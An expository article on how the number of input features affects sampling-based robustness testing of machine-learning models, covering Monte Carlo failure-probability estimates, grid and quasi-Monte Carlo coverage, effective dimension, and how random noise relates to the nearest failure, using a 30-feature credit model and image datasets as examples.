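# The curse of dimensionality in sampling-based robustness testing of machine-learning models

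## What a sampling-based robustness test measures

Sampling-based robustness testing checks whether a machine-learning model still gives acceptable outputs when its inputs change slightly. The tester takes an input, generates many randomly changed versions of it, runs the model on each and counts how often the output is unacceptable. The method is appealing largely because it works on almost any model the tester can run. Testing becomes difficult when many quantities can change at once, such as the dozens in a table of financial data or the thousands in a small photograph. The problems that come with many variables are usually called "the curse of dimensionality", and some of them harm a sampling test far more than others.

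### A credit model with 30 features

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. Each application has 30 numeric features, such as income, outstanding debt and the age of the oldest account. The number of features is the *dimension*, so here d = 30. The bank rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and approves applications that score above a threshold. One applicant, whose data form the point x₀, is approved. But the data contain errors, because an income figure is a year old and a balance is an estimate. The tester wants to know whether errors of this size could turn the approval into a refusal.

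To sample such errors, the tester has to state which ones can occur and how often. This statement is the *perturbation distribution*, the probability distribution from which the test draws changed inputs. In the example, each feature moves independently by an amount between −0.05 and +0.05, with every amount in that range equally likely. The changed inputs fill a 30-dimensional cube of side 0.1 centred on x₀. The *failure region* F is the set of inputs on which the model violates the property under test, here the inputs that lead to a refusal. The *failure probability* p is the chance that a changed input lands in F:

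$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\; q(x)\, dx$$

Here q is the density of the perturbation distribution, and the indicator equals 1 inside the failure region F and 0 outside it. Because q is uniform in this example, p is the share of the cube's volume that lies in F.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues proposed this integral as a measure of a network's robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They describe the property with a function s(x) that is negative when the model passes and zero or greater when it fails. For the credit model, s is the threshold minus the score. For an image classifier, it is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, a definition that *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses. Unlike a pass/fail result, s shows how close a passing input came to failing.

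"Failure" also needs a definition. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, distinguish three in common use. A failure can be any change in the prediction, a prediction that differs from the original input's true label, or a prediction that differs from the changed input's true label. The third is the most natural for credit decisions, because a large enough fall in income might justify a refusal, but labels for the changed inputs are usually unavailable. Under the first definition, even a model that refuses everyone has a failure probability of zero.

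### Existence, probability and distance

Testers often treat three questions about the failure region as one: whether any allowed change makes the model fail, how probable failure is under the stated distribution, and how far the original input is from the *nearest failure*, the closest input on which the model fails. Distance here means the largest change in any single feature. Three imaginary versions of the credit model show that the answers to these questions are only loosely related.

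| The model refuses when | Does a failure exist? | Failure probability | Nearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| income falls by more than 0.04 | yes | 1 in 10 | 0.04 |
| income falls by between 0.01 and 0.02 | yes | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |
| all 30 features move the harmful way by more than 0.04 | yes | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.04 |

The top and bottom rows both have a failure at the same distance, yet their failure probabilities differ by a factor of 10²⁹. The two income rows have equal failure probabilities, but the nearest failure is four times closer in one than in the other. These comparisons also depend on how distance is measured. In straight-line distance, the nearest failure is at 0.04 in the top row and about 0.22 in the bottom row. Webb and colleagues called the smallest failing perturbation an unsatisfying metric for many applications because it conveys little about how common failures are.

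Other authors divide the questions slightly differently. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists four: whether a failure exists within a given radius, how large a radius is free of failures, which perturbation damages the prediction most, and how probable failure is. For systems that act over time in a simulated environment, the Stanford AI Lab separates finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and equally strong in every direction, larger changes are always less likely, so the most likely failure is also the nearest one. Under the uniform noise of the credit example, all failing inputs in the cube are equally likely, so there is no single most likely failure.

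A single failing draw proves that a failure exists, but no number of passing draws proves that none does. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats it as a logical error to take a search that found nothing as a proof about every input. If the failure region has a probability of one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 independent draws misses it about nine times in ten. A cleverer search can miss it too. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes the size of a model's vulnerable region from whether a particular attack can reach it, and notes that a given attack may not efficiently reach even a large region.

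Proving that no failure exists requires formal verification, which analyzes the network mathematically instead of trying inputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with problem size. Verifiers therefore either compute approximate bounds or use much more computation to get complete answers. The international standards body ISO (2023) has published a methodology for these formal methods, and a draft that ISO (2025) circulated for comment covers statistical methods in a separate part.

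A defender facing an attacker needs to know whether a failure exists and how far it is from the original input, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Someone who can edit all 30 fields of an application can exploit the failure in the bottom row of the table as surely as the one in the top row. An engineer worried about stale records or sensor noise needs to know the probability of failure, and can ignore a one-in-10³⁰ failure as long as the noise model is right.

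The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim under audit. One counterexample refutes a developer's claim that no change within a certain radius causes a failure, but it can't settle whether failures occur less than once in a million draws. Mangal, Nori and Orso make this point about probabilistic properties in general in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*. The choice of inputs also matters, because an average over a test set can hide the samples that are easiest to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) therefore makes finding those samples the auditor's job, and it ranks a failure as more severe if a smaller perturbation produces it.

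### The case for a probability, and the case against

*Worst-case robustness* means that no allowed perturbation causes a failure, however improbable that perturbation is. Webb and colleagues raise two objections to using it as the only standard. First, finding a counterexample shows that a model is not robust but doesn't show how bad it is. Second, when no counterexample exists, proving this may require an impractical amount of computation. They give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly fail on some input, and the manufacturer must still decide whether to deploy it. Since most applications tolerate some risk, Webb and colleagues think it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below the tolerated level.

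Wang, Webb and Rainforth add a hypothetical case where the worst-case standard could favour the wrong model. Two networks diagnose disease from medical images, which contain random noise that varies between hospitals' machines. The first is perfectly robust on 80% of images, but noise often causes errors on the rest. The second withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, though it is perfectly robust on far fewer images. A worst-case score ranks the first network higher, but patients are probably better off with the second. The same reasoning applies wherever the noise really is random.

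A failure probability is always relative to a perturbation distribution, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that testers rarely know the right one. The literature mostly uses Gaussian or uniform noise as a convenient illustration. The choice of distribution can greatly change the result. In the bottom row of the credit table, the failure probability of one in 10³⁰ assumes that the 30 errors are independent. If all 30 features instead come from one outdated record and move the harmful way together, by the same amount, the failure probability is one in ten, even though each feature taken alone has the same distribution as before.

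Wang, Zhang and colleagues respond by searching a family of distributions for the one under which the model does worst. They prove that the resulting score is never higher than the score under any single distribution in the family and never lower than the worst-case score. If the family includes distributions that put all their probability on one point, the score equals the worst-case score, because an attacker is in effect a perturbation distribution concentrated on a failing input. Sampling-based and worst-case robustness are therefore two ends of one scale. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a training method that falls between them, requiring robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

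Wang, Webb and Rainforth, however, found that robustness to one kind of random noise carried over well to other kinds, and concluded that a tester need not know the exact distribution. This is reassuring about average performance over a large dataset, but much less so about a failure probability of one in a million, which depends on rare combinations of errors. The practical rule is to name the input distribution for which each verdict holds, as *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking compiled networks, does for its own results.

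*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises a different objection, classing probabilistic robustness as unverifiable from samples. A finite test can only support a statement of the form "with high probability, the probability of failure is low", and the paper finds this nesting unsatisfactory. The inner probability concerns the perturbations, and the outer one concerns the test's random draws. But every statistical estimate has this form, including those from opinion polls and drug trials, so the objection applies to careless wording more than to the measure.

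### Estimating the probability by counting

The simplest estimate is *plain Monte Carlo*: draw N independent inputs from the perturbation distribution, run the model on each, and report the share that fail. On average over many repetitions of the test, the estimate equals p. Any single run will be off by some amount, and the *variance*, the average squared deviation from p, is p(1 − p)/N. The *relative error* is the square root of the variance divided by p itself:

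$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

With 10,000 draws, the relative error is 3% when p is one in ten and 32% when p is one in a thousand. For the bottom row of the credit table, the standard deviation is only 10⁻¹⁷, but p is so much smaller that dividing by it gives a relative error of 10¹³. In practice such a test finds no failures and returns an estimate of exactly zero, called a *zero estimate*. A model with no failures would give the same result.

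These formulas apply to one applicant. A bank may care more about the average failure probability over all its applicants, which is often easier to estimate. Wang, Webb and Rainforth observed that a few fragile inputs usually dominate the average, so poor relative accuracy on the very robust inputs hardly matters. They often got adequate results from a single random perturbation per input, though this gives almost no information about any particular applicant.

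Plain Monte Carlo requires only *black-box access*, which lets the tester submit inputs and see outputs. With *white-box access*, the tester can also inspect the network's weights and compute gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in each feature. In Zhao's survey of estimators, the black-box methods include simple counting and splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. The white-box methods use gradients to steer the sampling, or derive bounds layer by layer. A bank that licenses its model from a vendor may have only black-box access, and sometimes sees decisions without scores.

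### What the curse of dimensionality refers to

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of decisions. Bellman (1954) explained that trying every sequence to find the best one is often impractical even for moderate problems, and wrote of the "price of excessive dimensionality". Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, traces the famous version to the preface of a 1956 report, where Bellman used it for the difficulties of having many variables.

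Donoho (2000), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, recounts Bellman's calculation that a grid with a spacing of one tenth has 10¹⁰ points in ten dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Donoho also finds that if all one knows about a function of d variables is a limit on how fast it can change, then minimising it, approximating it everywhere or integrating it to within an error of ε each takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations on a grid. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* defines the term strictly, as applying to problems for which even the best possible algorithm needs an amount of computation that grows exponentially with dimension, and notes that convex optimisation is not such a problem. Looser uses of the term include facts of geometry. Ellis, for instance, counts the fact that random points in a high-dimensional cube lie mostly near its faces as a version of the curse.

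The formula for the variance of plain Monte Carlo does not contain the dimension d, even though the failure probability is an integral over 30 dimensions and Donoho lists integration among the problems affected by the curse of dimensionality. Dimension can still hurt a sampling test in three ways, and each appears separately in the credit model.

Adding features can increase the number of model runs needed to cover the input space. With 30 features, testing every combination of ten values per feature takes 10³⁰ runs, whatever the failure region looks like. This matters for ruling out failures by trying everything, but not for estimating the failure probability p.

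Adding features can make failures rarer. If a refusal requires every feature to move in the harmful direction by more than 0.04, each additional feature divides the failure probability by ten. But if the refusal depends on income alone, the probability stays at one in ten regardless of the other 29 features. The relevant quantity is therefore the *effective dimension*, the number of directions in input space on which the outcome mainly depends, which can be far smaller than the number of features, d.

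High dimensionality can also make reweighted samples unreliable. When failures are rare, a tester may use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that produces more failures and then multiplies each result by a weight to correct for the change in distribution. If the features are independent, the weight is a product of one factor per feature, so a factor of 1.2 for each of 30 features gives a weight of about 237.

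## Theory: exhaustive coverage and random estimates as features are added

### Trying every case

Testing every combination of k levels for each of d features takes k^d tests. With only five levels, the 30 features of the credit model require 5³⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁰, tests. A computer that runs a million tests a second would need about 30 million years. Adding a 31st feature would multiply that time by five.

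Rearranging the test points does not help much, because each one covers only a small volume. Suppose a tester wants every point of a ball of radius 1 to lie within a distance δ of some tested point. Each test covers at most a fraction δ^d of the ball's volume, so the tester needs at least (1/δ)^d points. In 30 dimensions that is about a billion points for δ = 1/2 and 10³⁰ for δ = 1/10. The same argument applies to the cube of changed loan applications. Five levels spaced 0.02 apart put every input within 0.01 of a tested one in each feature. Each test then covers 1/5³⁰ of the volume, so no other arrangement can cover the cube this closely with fewer points.

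Even a complete grid can give a badly wrong failure probability. The version of the credit model that refuses when income falls by between 0.01 and 0.02 fails on one random input in ten. The five grid levels change income by −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 or 0.04. None lies strictly inside the refusal band, so all 9 × 10²⁰ tests can pass. A set of 100 random draws would miss these failures with a probability of only about 3 in 100,000. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that a slab with almost no volume can contain 1/k of the points in a grid with k levels per feature, however many features there are.

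### What a smoothness bound buys

To conclude anything about the inputs between the grid points, the tester has to know how fast the score can change. A *Lipschitz bound* is a number L such that the scores of two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them. If an application passes by a margin m, no input within a distance m/L of it can fail. A finite number of tests can then prove that no failure exists, provided every tested point passes by at least m. The number of tests for the credit model depends steeply on the distance m/L:

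| Distance covered by each passing test | Tests needed | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | one microsecond |
| 0.025 | 2³⁰, about 10⁹ | 18 minutes |
| 0.017 | 3³⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 years |
| 0.01 | 5³⁰, about 9 × 10²⁰ | 30 million years |

Halving L can therefore turn an impossible test into an easy one. But a smaller L reduces only the base, and the exponent remains 30 until L is small enough for a single test to cover the whole cube.

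Even for smooth functions, the number of points needed to estimate an average also grows exponentially with dimension if the tester picks the points by a fixed rule. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II*, prove this by constructing a function that equals zero at each of the n tested points, rises with slope L away from the nearest one and levels off at 1. The tester sees only zeros, but the function is below 1 only inside n balls of radius 1/L. In high dimension, these balls fill almost none of the space unless n is exponentially large, so the true average is close to 1. Choosing each point based on earlier results does not help.

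Hinrichs and colleagues also show that, on the unit cube with L measured in straight-line distance, the exponent disappears exactly when L shrinks faster than 1/√d as features are added. The cube's diagonal has length √d, so such a function barely changes between opposite corners, and a single evaluation is enough to estimate its average. Extra smoothness of the ordinary kind does not have the same effect. The first paper in the series, *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012), proved that the number of evaluations grows faster than exponentially even for functions with r bounded continuous derivatives.

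### Why random draws escape the exponent

N. S. Bakhvalov proved a similar limit in 1959. If a function is known only to have bounded partial derivatives up to order r, then for any fixed set of n points, some such function produces an error of at least a constant times n^(−r/d). With r = 1 and d = 30 features, halving the guaranteed error takes 2³⁰ times as many points. Halving the typical error with random points takes four times as many, whatever the number of features.

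Owen explains why the two results do not contradict each other. In Bakhvalov's theorem, an adversary chooses the function after seeing the points, whereas plain Monte Carlo draws the points at random after the function is fixed, so the adversary cannot tailor the function to them. For the same reason, if the vendor of the credit model learns the 10,000 test inputs before the last round of training, the share of them that fail is no longer a fair estimate of the failure probability.

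The relative error of plain Monte Carlo, √((1 − p)/(pN)), does not include the number of features, d, because the tester records each draw only as a 1 for a failure or a 0 for a pass. The squared deviation from p is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so the variance of one draw is p(1 − p) for any d. Averaging N independent draws divides this variance by N. A relative error of ε therefore requires N = (1 − p)/(pε²) draws. For example, estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 10⁸ draws, whether there are three features or three million. Such a test finds about 100 failures, and a count of that size typically varies by about 10. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, that estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² samples.

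How long 10⁸ draws take depends on the model. They take 100 seconds at a million runs a second, but about 190 years if each run is a one-minute simulation. Adding features usually makes each run somewhat slower. It can also make failures rarer, which lowers p and so raises N.

### When no failure turns up

Tests with far fewer than 1/p draws usually find no failures. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives a structural engineering example in which p is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Over 30 independent runs of plain Monte Carlo, most of the small-budget estimates were exactly zero.

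A zero estimate is still informative if the tester reports it as an upper bound. The chance that N independent draws all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If 10,000 draws all come back clean, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about three in 10,000, because a larger p would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. To show that p is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million clean draws. These numbers are the same in any dimension.

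Those 3 million draws are only about a thirtieth of the number needed to estimate the same probability to within 10%. But even a model with a failure probability of one in ten million, ten times better than required, will fail the test about 26% of the time by producing at least one failure. To allow one failure, a tester has to plan for about 4.7 million draws from the start, because extending a test only after it has failed makes the stated confidence too high.

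### The volume of a convex body

Measuring the volume of a convex body shows how much randomness can help. A convex body is a solid without dents or holes, such as a ball or a cube. The tester can check only whether a given point is inside the body, much as someone with black-box access to the credit model can check only whether it refuses a given application.

In 1986, György Elekes showed that no deterministic method can accurately approximate the volume of a high-dimensional convex body by checking whether a manageable number of points lie inside it. Suppose a tester checks n points in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and finds that all of them are inside the body. The body might be the whole ball, or it might be only the smallest convex body that contains those n points. Elekes showed that n balls of radius 1/2 cover the smaller body, so its volume is at most n/2^d of the whole ball's.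 In 30 dimensions, after a million checks, the two possible volumes still differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravindran Kannan found a randomised method for estimating the volume of a body, with a running time that grows only as a power of the dimension. In high dimensions, points drawn from a surrounding cube can almost all miss the body, since even a ball fills only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the 30-dimensional cube around it. Their method instead uses a series of nested bodies, starting from one of known volume, each only moderately larger than the last. For each neighbouring pair, a random walk produces nearly uniform points inside the larger body, and the share that falls in the smaller one estimates the ratio of their volumes. Combining these ratios with the known volume gives an estimate for the final body. Splitting similarly breaks a small failure probability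 into a product of larger probabilities.

The guarantee depends on convexity, which lets the random walk reach every part of the body quickly. The failure region of a neural network can have inward dents or consist of several separate pieces, and a walk that starts in one piece may never reach the others. The theorem shows that random methods can succeed where every deterministic method fails, but it does not guarantee that they will work on any particular network.

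### Spreading the points evenly

Random draws leave clumps and gaps. *Stratification* spaces them more evenly by dividing the input space into cells and drawing from each. Dividing every feature's range into k intervals produces k^d cells, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does for a grid. Two intervals per feature give about a billion cells in 30 dimensions. Stratifying on a few well-chosen features requires far fewer cells and can work very well. If the credit model refuses when income falls by more than 0.04, one draw from each of ten equal income bands gives exactly one failure, which matches the true rate of one in ten. Using ten bands of account age instead would not improve the estimate, because this failure depends only on income.

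*Latin hypercube sampling* spreads the draws over every feature at once without multiplying the number of cells. It divides the range of each feature into N equal slices and combines them at random, so that each slice contains exactly one of the N draws. The outcome can be written as a sum of parts, with one part that depends on income alone, another on debt alone, another on the interaction of income and debt, and so on up to the interaction of all 30 features. If the features are independent, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance. With many draws, Latin hypercube sampling removes the variance from the single-feature parts, known as additive effects, but barely reduces the variance from the interactions.

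Latin hypercube sampling can reduce the variance of a failure-probability estimate greatly or hardly at all, depending on how many features the failure involves. When the refusal depends on income alone, all the variance is additive and Latin hypercube sampling removes it. When a refusal requires two features to move in the harmful direction by more than 0.04, only 18% of the variance is additive. When it requires all 30 to do so, the additive share is about 3 parts in 10²⁸.

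*Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods replace random draws with points constructed to spread evenly over combinations of features as well as over each feature. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality bounds the error by the unevenness of the points multiplied by a measure of how much the function varies. The unevenness, or *star discrepancy*, is the largest gap between the volume of a box with one corner at the origin and the share of points inside it. The best sequences known have a discrepancy of order (log n)^d/n. For a fixed number of features, this eventually falls much faster than the 1/√n error of plain Monte Carlo.

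With 30 features and a million points, the bound (log n)³⁰/n is about 10²⁸. A discrepancy can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until n reaches about 10⁶⁵, leaving out constant factors. Chen, Jiang and Kirk (2025), in *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy*, recall that such bounds led to a long-held belief that quasi-Monte Carlo was unsuitable above about ten dimensions.

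### Effective dimension

Spassimir Paskov and Joseph Traub found the counterexample in finance in the early 1990s, when they used quasi-Monte Carlo to value securities backed by 30-year mortgages. This requires an integral over 360 variables, one for each month. Quasi-Monte Carlo clearly beat plain Monte Carlo. In a later test on the hardest of these integrals, 170 quasi-Monte Carlo points were as accurate as 2,700 random points.

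This is because the 360 variables hardly interacted. Owen reports that single-month effects accounted for about 99.96% of the variance in one similar integral and 94.1% in a deliberately harder one. Well-spread points integrate single-variable effects very accurately, and the small remainder contributed only a tiny error.

Effective dimension has two exact definitions in this field. In the *superposition* sense, it is the smallest r such that parts involving at most r variables account for 99% of the variance. In the *truncation* sense, it is the smallest r such that the first r variables together account for 99% of the variance. The integral that is 99.96% additive has an effective dimension of 1 in the superposition sense, even though it depends on hundreds of monthly variables.

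Newer constructions still rely on this kind of structure. Chen and colleagues start from n² random points and repeatedly split them into balanced halves, ending with n well-spread sets of n points each. If every variable matters equally, their error bound contains log n raised to a power proportional to d. The bound becomes independent of dimension only if the importance of successive variables falls off fast enough. Theoretical guarantees of good results in any dimension tend to rest on the same assumption. Owen notes that in one typical setting, interactions among three or more variables can contribute at most 1% of the largest variance the theory allows.

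A function's effective dimension is seldom clear from its formula, so people usually find out by trying the method. Owen tried it on five engineering functions with six to ten inputs, using ten randomised sets of 1,024 points. The variance, compared with that from the same number of plain Monte Carlo draws, was about 2 million times lower for an electrical circuit but only 3.4 times lower for a robot arm.

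### Why a pass/fail outcome is harder

All five functions are continuous, whereas a failure test returns 0 or 1 and jumps at the edge of the failure region. For such a test, the Koksma–Hlawka inequality usually gives no finite bound, because the function's variation is generally infinite unless the region's edges are parallel to the feature axes.

Randomised quasi-Monte Carlo still works on these functions, but it gains little over plain Monte Carlo. *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities along the boundary* (He, 2017) restates a result by He and Wang that the typical error falls at least as fast as about n^(−1/2 − 1/(4d − 2)). With 30 features the exponent is −0.508, compared with −0.5 for plain Monte Carlo. At a million points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error is guaranteed to be only about 11% smaller. If all the edges are parallel to the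 axes, the rate improves to nearly 1/n. The credit model that refuses only when all 30 features move the harmful way has such edges, but an error of around one in a million is far too large to estimate a failure probability of one in 10³⁰.

Jumps also create interactions between features. Suppose the credit score is a weighted sum of all 30 features. Because the score is additive, well-spread points would estimate its average very accurately. But the features interact in the refusal decision, because whether a drop in income changes the decision depends on how close the other 29 features have already brought the score to the threshold.

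Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, measure this effect for outcomes that depend on a weighted sum of independent Gaussian features. They use the *mean dimension*, which is the average number of features involved in each part of the outcome, with parts weighted by their variance. If the outcome has a fixed Lipschitz bound as a function of the sum, the mean dimension stays below a fixed limit as features are added. If the outcome jumps, the mean dimension can grow in proportion to √d, especially when the weight is spread evenly over the features. A refusal can therefore depend on a single direction in input space and still involve large interactions among the features. A tester who knows the direction can stratify along it, but spreading points evenly over each feature separately helps much less.

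One remedy is *preintegration*, which averages over one feature exactly and samples the others. For each draw of the other 29 features, the tester finds the income at which the score crosses the threshold and records the probability of a refusal instead of a 0 or 1. If the score always rises with income, a few extra model runs are enough to find the crossing. Hoyt and Owen give an example where the mean dimension grows like √d without preintegration but stays bounded with it, because one feature keeps a substantial weight however many others are added. In another of their examples, preintegration increases the mean dimension, which still grows like √d.

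Mean dimension can be estimated by changing one feature at a time. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) applies this approach to a neural network that recognises digits from 784 pixels, and reports that interactions among 100 or more inputs cannot be meaningfully large. This is encouraging for estimating the network's average output, but a rare failure could still depend on many pixels at once.

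When failures are rare, the mean dimension is approximately the sum, over all features, of the chance that redrawing that feature alone turns a random failing input into a passing one. The exact value is this sum divided by the overall chance of passing. If refusal depends on income falling by more than 0.04, only redrawing income can reverse it, and does so nine times in ten. The overall chance of passing is also nine in ten, so the mean dimension is exactly 1. If refusal needs all 30 features to move the harmful way, redrawing any one of them reverses it nine times in ten, and the mean dimension is 27. To measure this on a real model, the tester first has to find some failures.

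## Theory: random noise and the nearest failure in high dimension

Random draws can miss a failure even when it is very close to the original input. In a space with many dimensions, only a small part of a random change moves the input towards the failure, and the rest has no effect on the outcome.

### A flat boundary

Suppose the credit model refuses an application whenever a weighted sum of its features falls below a threshold. The *decision boundary*, the surface that separates approvals from refusals, is then flat. Let r be the straight-line distance from the applicant's data x₀ to this boundary, which is also the distance to the nearest failure. To keep the formula exact, we replace the uniform errors with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every feature.

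Each draw splits into a part parallel to the boundary and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part cannot change the decision. The perpendicular part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, because the noise has the same spread in every direction. The model fails when that number exceeds r, so the failure probability is Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t.

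The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squares that average σ² each. Its typical length is therefore R = σ√d, and in high dimension almost every draw has a length close to R. Writing the failure probability in terms of R gives

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r\sqrt{d}}{R}\right)$$

A draw of length R typically moves the input only about R/√d towards or away from the boundary. The next table shows the effect when the failure is ten times closer than a typical draw (r/R = 0.1). The last three rows use the image sizes of the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs).

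| Features | Example | r in units of σ | Failure probability | Draws per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | credit model | 0.55 | 0.29 | 3 |
| 100 | | 1 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 784 | MNIST | 2.8 | 0.003 | 390 |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 67 million |
| 150,528 | ImageNet | 39 | 10⁻³²⁹ | 10³²⁹ |

In the credit model, which has 30 features, a flat failure boundary has to be 4.75σ away for the failure probability to be as low as one in a million. That distance is 87% of the typical noise length. A rare failure behind a flat boundary is therefore also distant in this model, although in a photograph it can be very near relative to the typical noise length.

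The effect does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that a perturbation drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball of radius δ has at most a ½(1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2) chance of crossing a flat boundary at distance r. With δ = 10r and 3,072 features, this bound is about one in ten million.

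### How the noise scales

The table keeps the noise length R fixed, so each feature receives less noise as d grows. If a tester keeps σ fixed instead, the failure probability Φ(−r/σ) does not depend on d. A boundary one standard deviation away gives a failure probability of 0.16 with either 30 or 150,528 features. As features are added, the typical draw's distance from the input still exceeds that of the nearest failure by more and more, but the test finds failures just as often.

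The source of the errors determines which version applies. Sensor noise affects each pixel separately, so a camera with more pixels can have the same σ and a larger R. A limit on the total change to an input keeps R fixed, so the typical change per pixel shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

The distance r can also depend on d. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as features are added, and the failure probability stays above a fixed positive level. Random noise misses nearby failures only if the inputs keep some margin from the boundary.

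Correlation in the noise can eliminate the effect. If all 30 features move together, as with the outdated record, and the score weights them equally, the noise points directly toward or away from the boundary. The failure probability is then Φ(−r/R) in any number of dimensions, which is 0.46 for r/R = 0.1. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to correlated Gaussian noise and several other kinds.

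### Curved boundaries

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, related random and worst-case noise for linear classifiers. Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the curvature is small, a change in a random direction must still be about √d times as long as the shortest failing change to cause a failure. They call this a "blessing of dimensionality" because it makes random noise easier to resist. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proves a similar asymmetry for linear regression. As dimension grows, the loss of accuracy from resisting most perturbations vanishes, but the loss from resisting all of them does not.

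The condition on curvature is strict. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary where it bends most sharply. For random noise, their theorem applies only if the ball's radius is at least 5d times the distance r to the nearest failure, which is more than 15,000r for CIFAR-10.

A rough calculation shows why. A surface with radius of curvature a departs from its tangent plane by about R²/(2a) at a sideways distance of R. With 3,072 features, r = 0.1R and a = 10R (100 times r), the departure is 0.05R, half the distance to the boundary. If the surface bends towards the input in every direction, a typical draw has to travel only 0.05R towards the boundary instead of 0.1R, and the failure probability rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 0.003. If it bends away in every direction, the draw has to travel 0.15R, and the probability falls below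 10⁻¹⁶. If it bends towards the input in some directions and away in others, the departures largely cancel.

Fawzi and colleagues tested a milder case than pure random noise. They picked m random directions and searched for the smallest combination of them that caused a failure. The theory predicts that this change has size √(d/m) times r. On four image networks, the measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, with m as low as 1% of d. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times larger than the smallest one. The experiments did not test single random directions, where the curvature condition is hardest to meet.

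Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. It was close in all 50, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. If the boundary were a single flat surface, only the direction perpendicular to it would reach it, because the others would run parallel to it.

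Paiton and colleagues also found that every boundary point they measured curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near the image tended to be away from it, which by itself makes random failures rarer than the flat formula predicts. The extra nearby directions make random failures more common, so the formula could overestimate or underestimate how often they occur. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on failing inputs found by an attack, made the boundaries flatter.

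### Reading the formula backwards

The flat-boundary formula also converts a failure rate into a distance, r = −σΦ⁻¹(p). Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use it to argue that errors under random noise and failures very close to the original image are manifestations of the same phenomenon. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, a flat boundary must be 0.23 from the image. In CIFAR-10, such noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. On this argument, an ordinary error rate under noise is enough to explain nearby failures, even without a strangely shaped boundary.

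To test the idea, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each image had a 1% error rate, then ran an attack to look for the nearest failure. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the relation between noise level and distance was close to what a flat boundary predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with failures further away than predicted. The attack gives only an upper limit on the true distance. Failures at a 1% rate are also common enough to count with a few hundred draws, so the agreement is little evidence about failure probabilities near 10⁻⁸.

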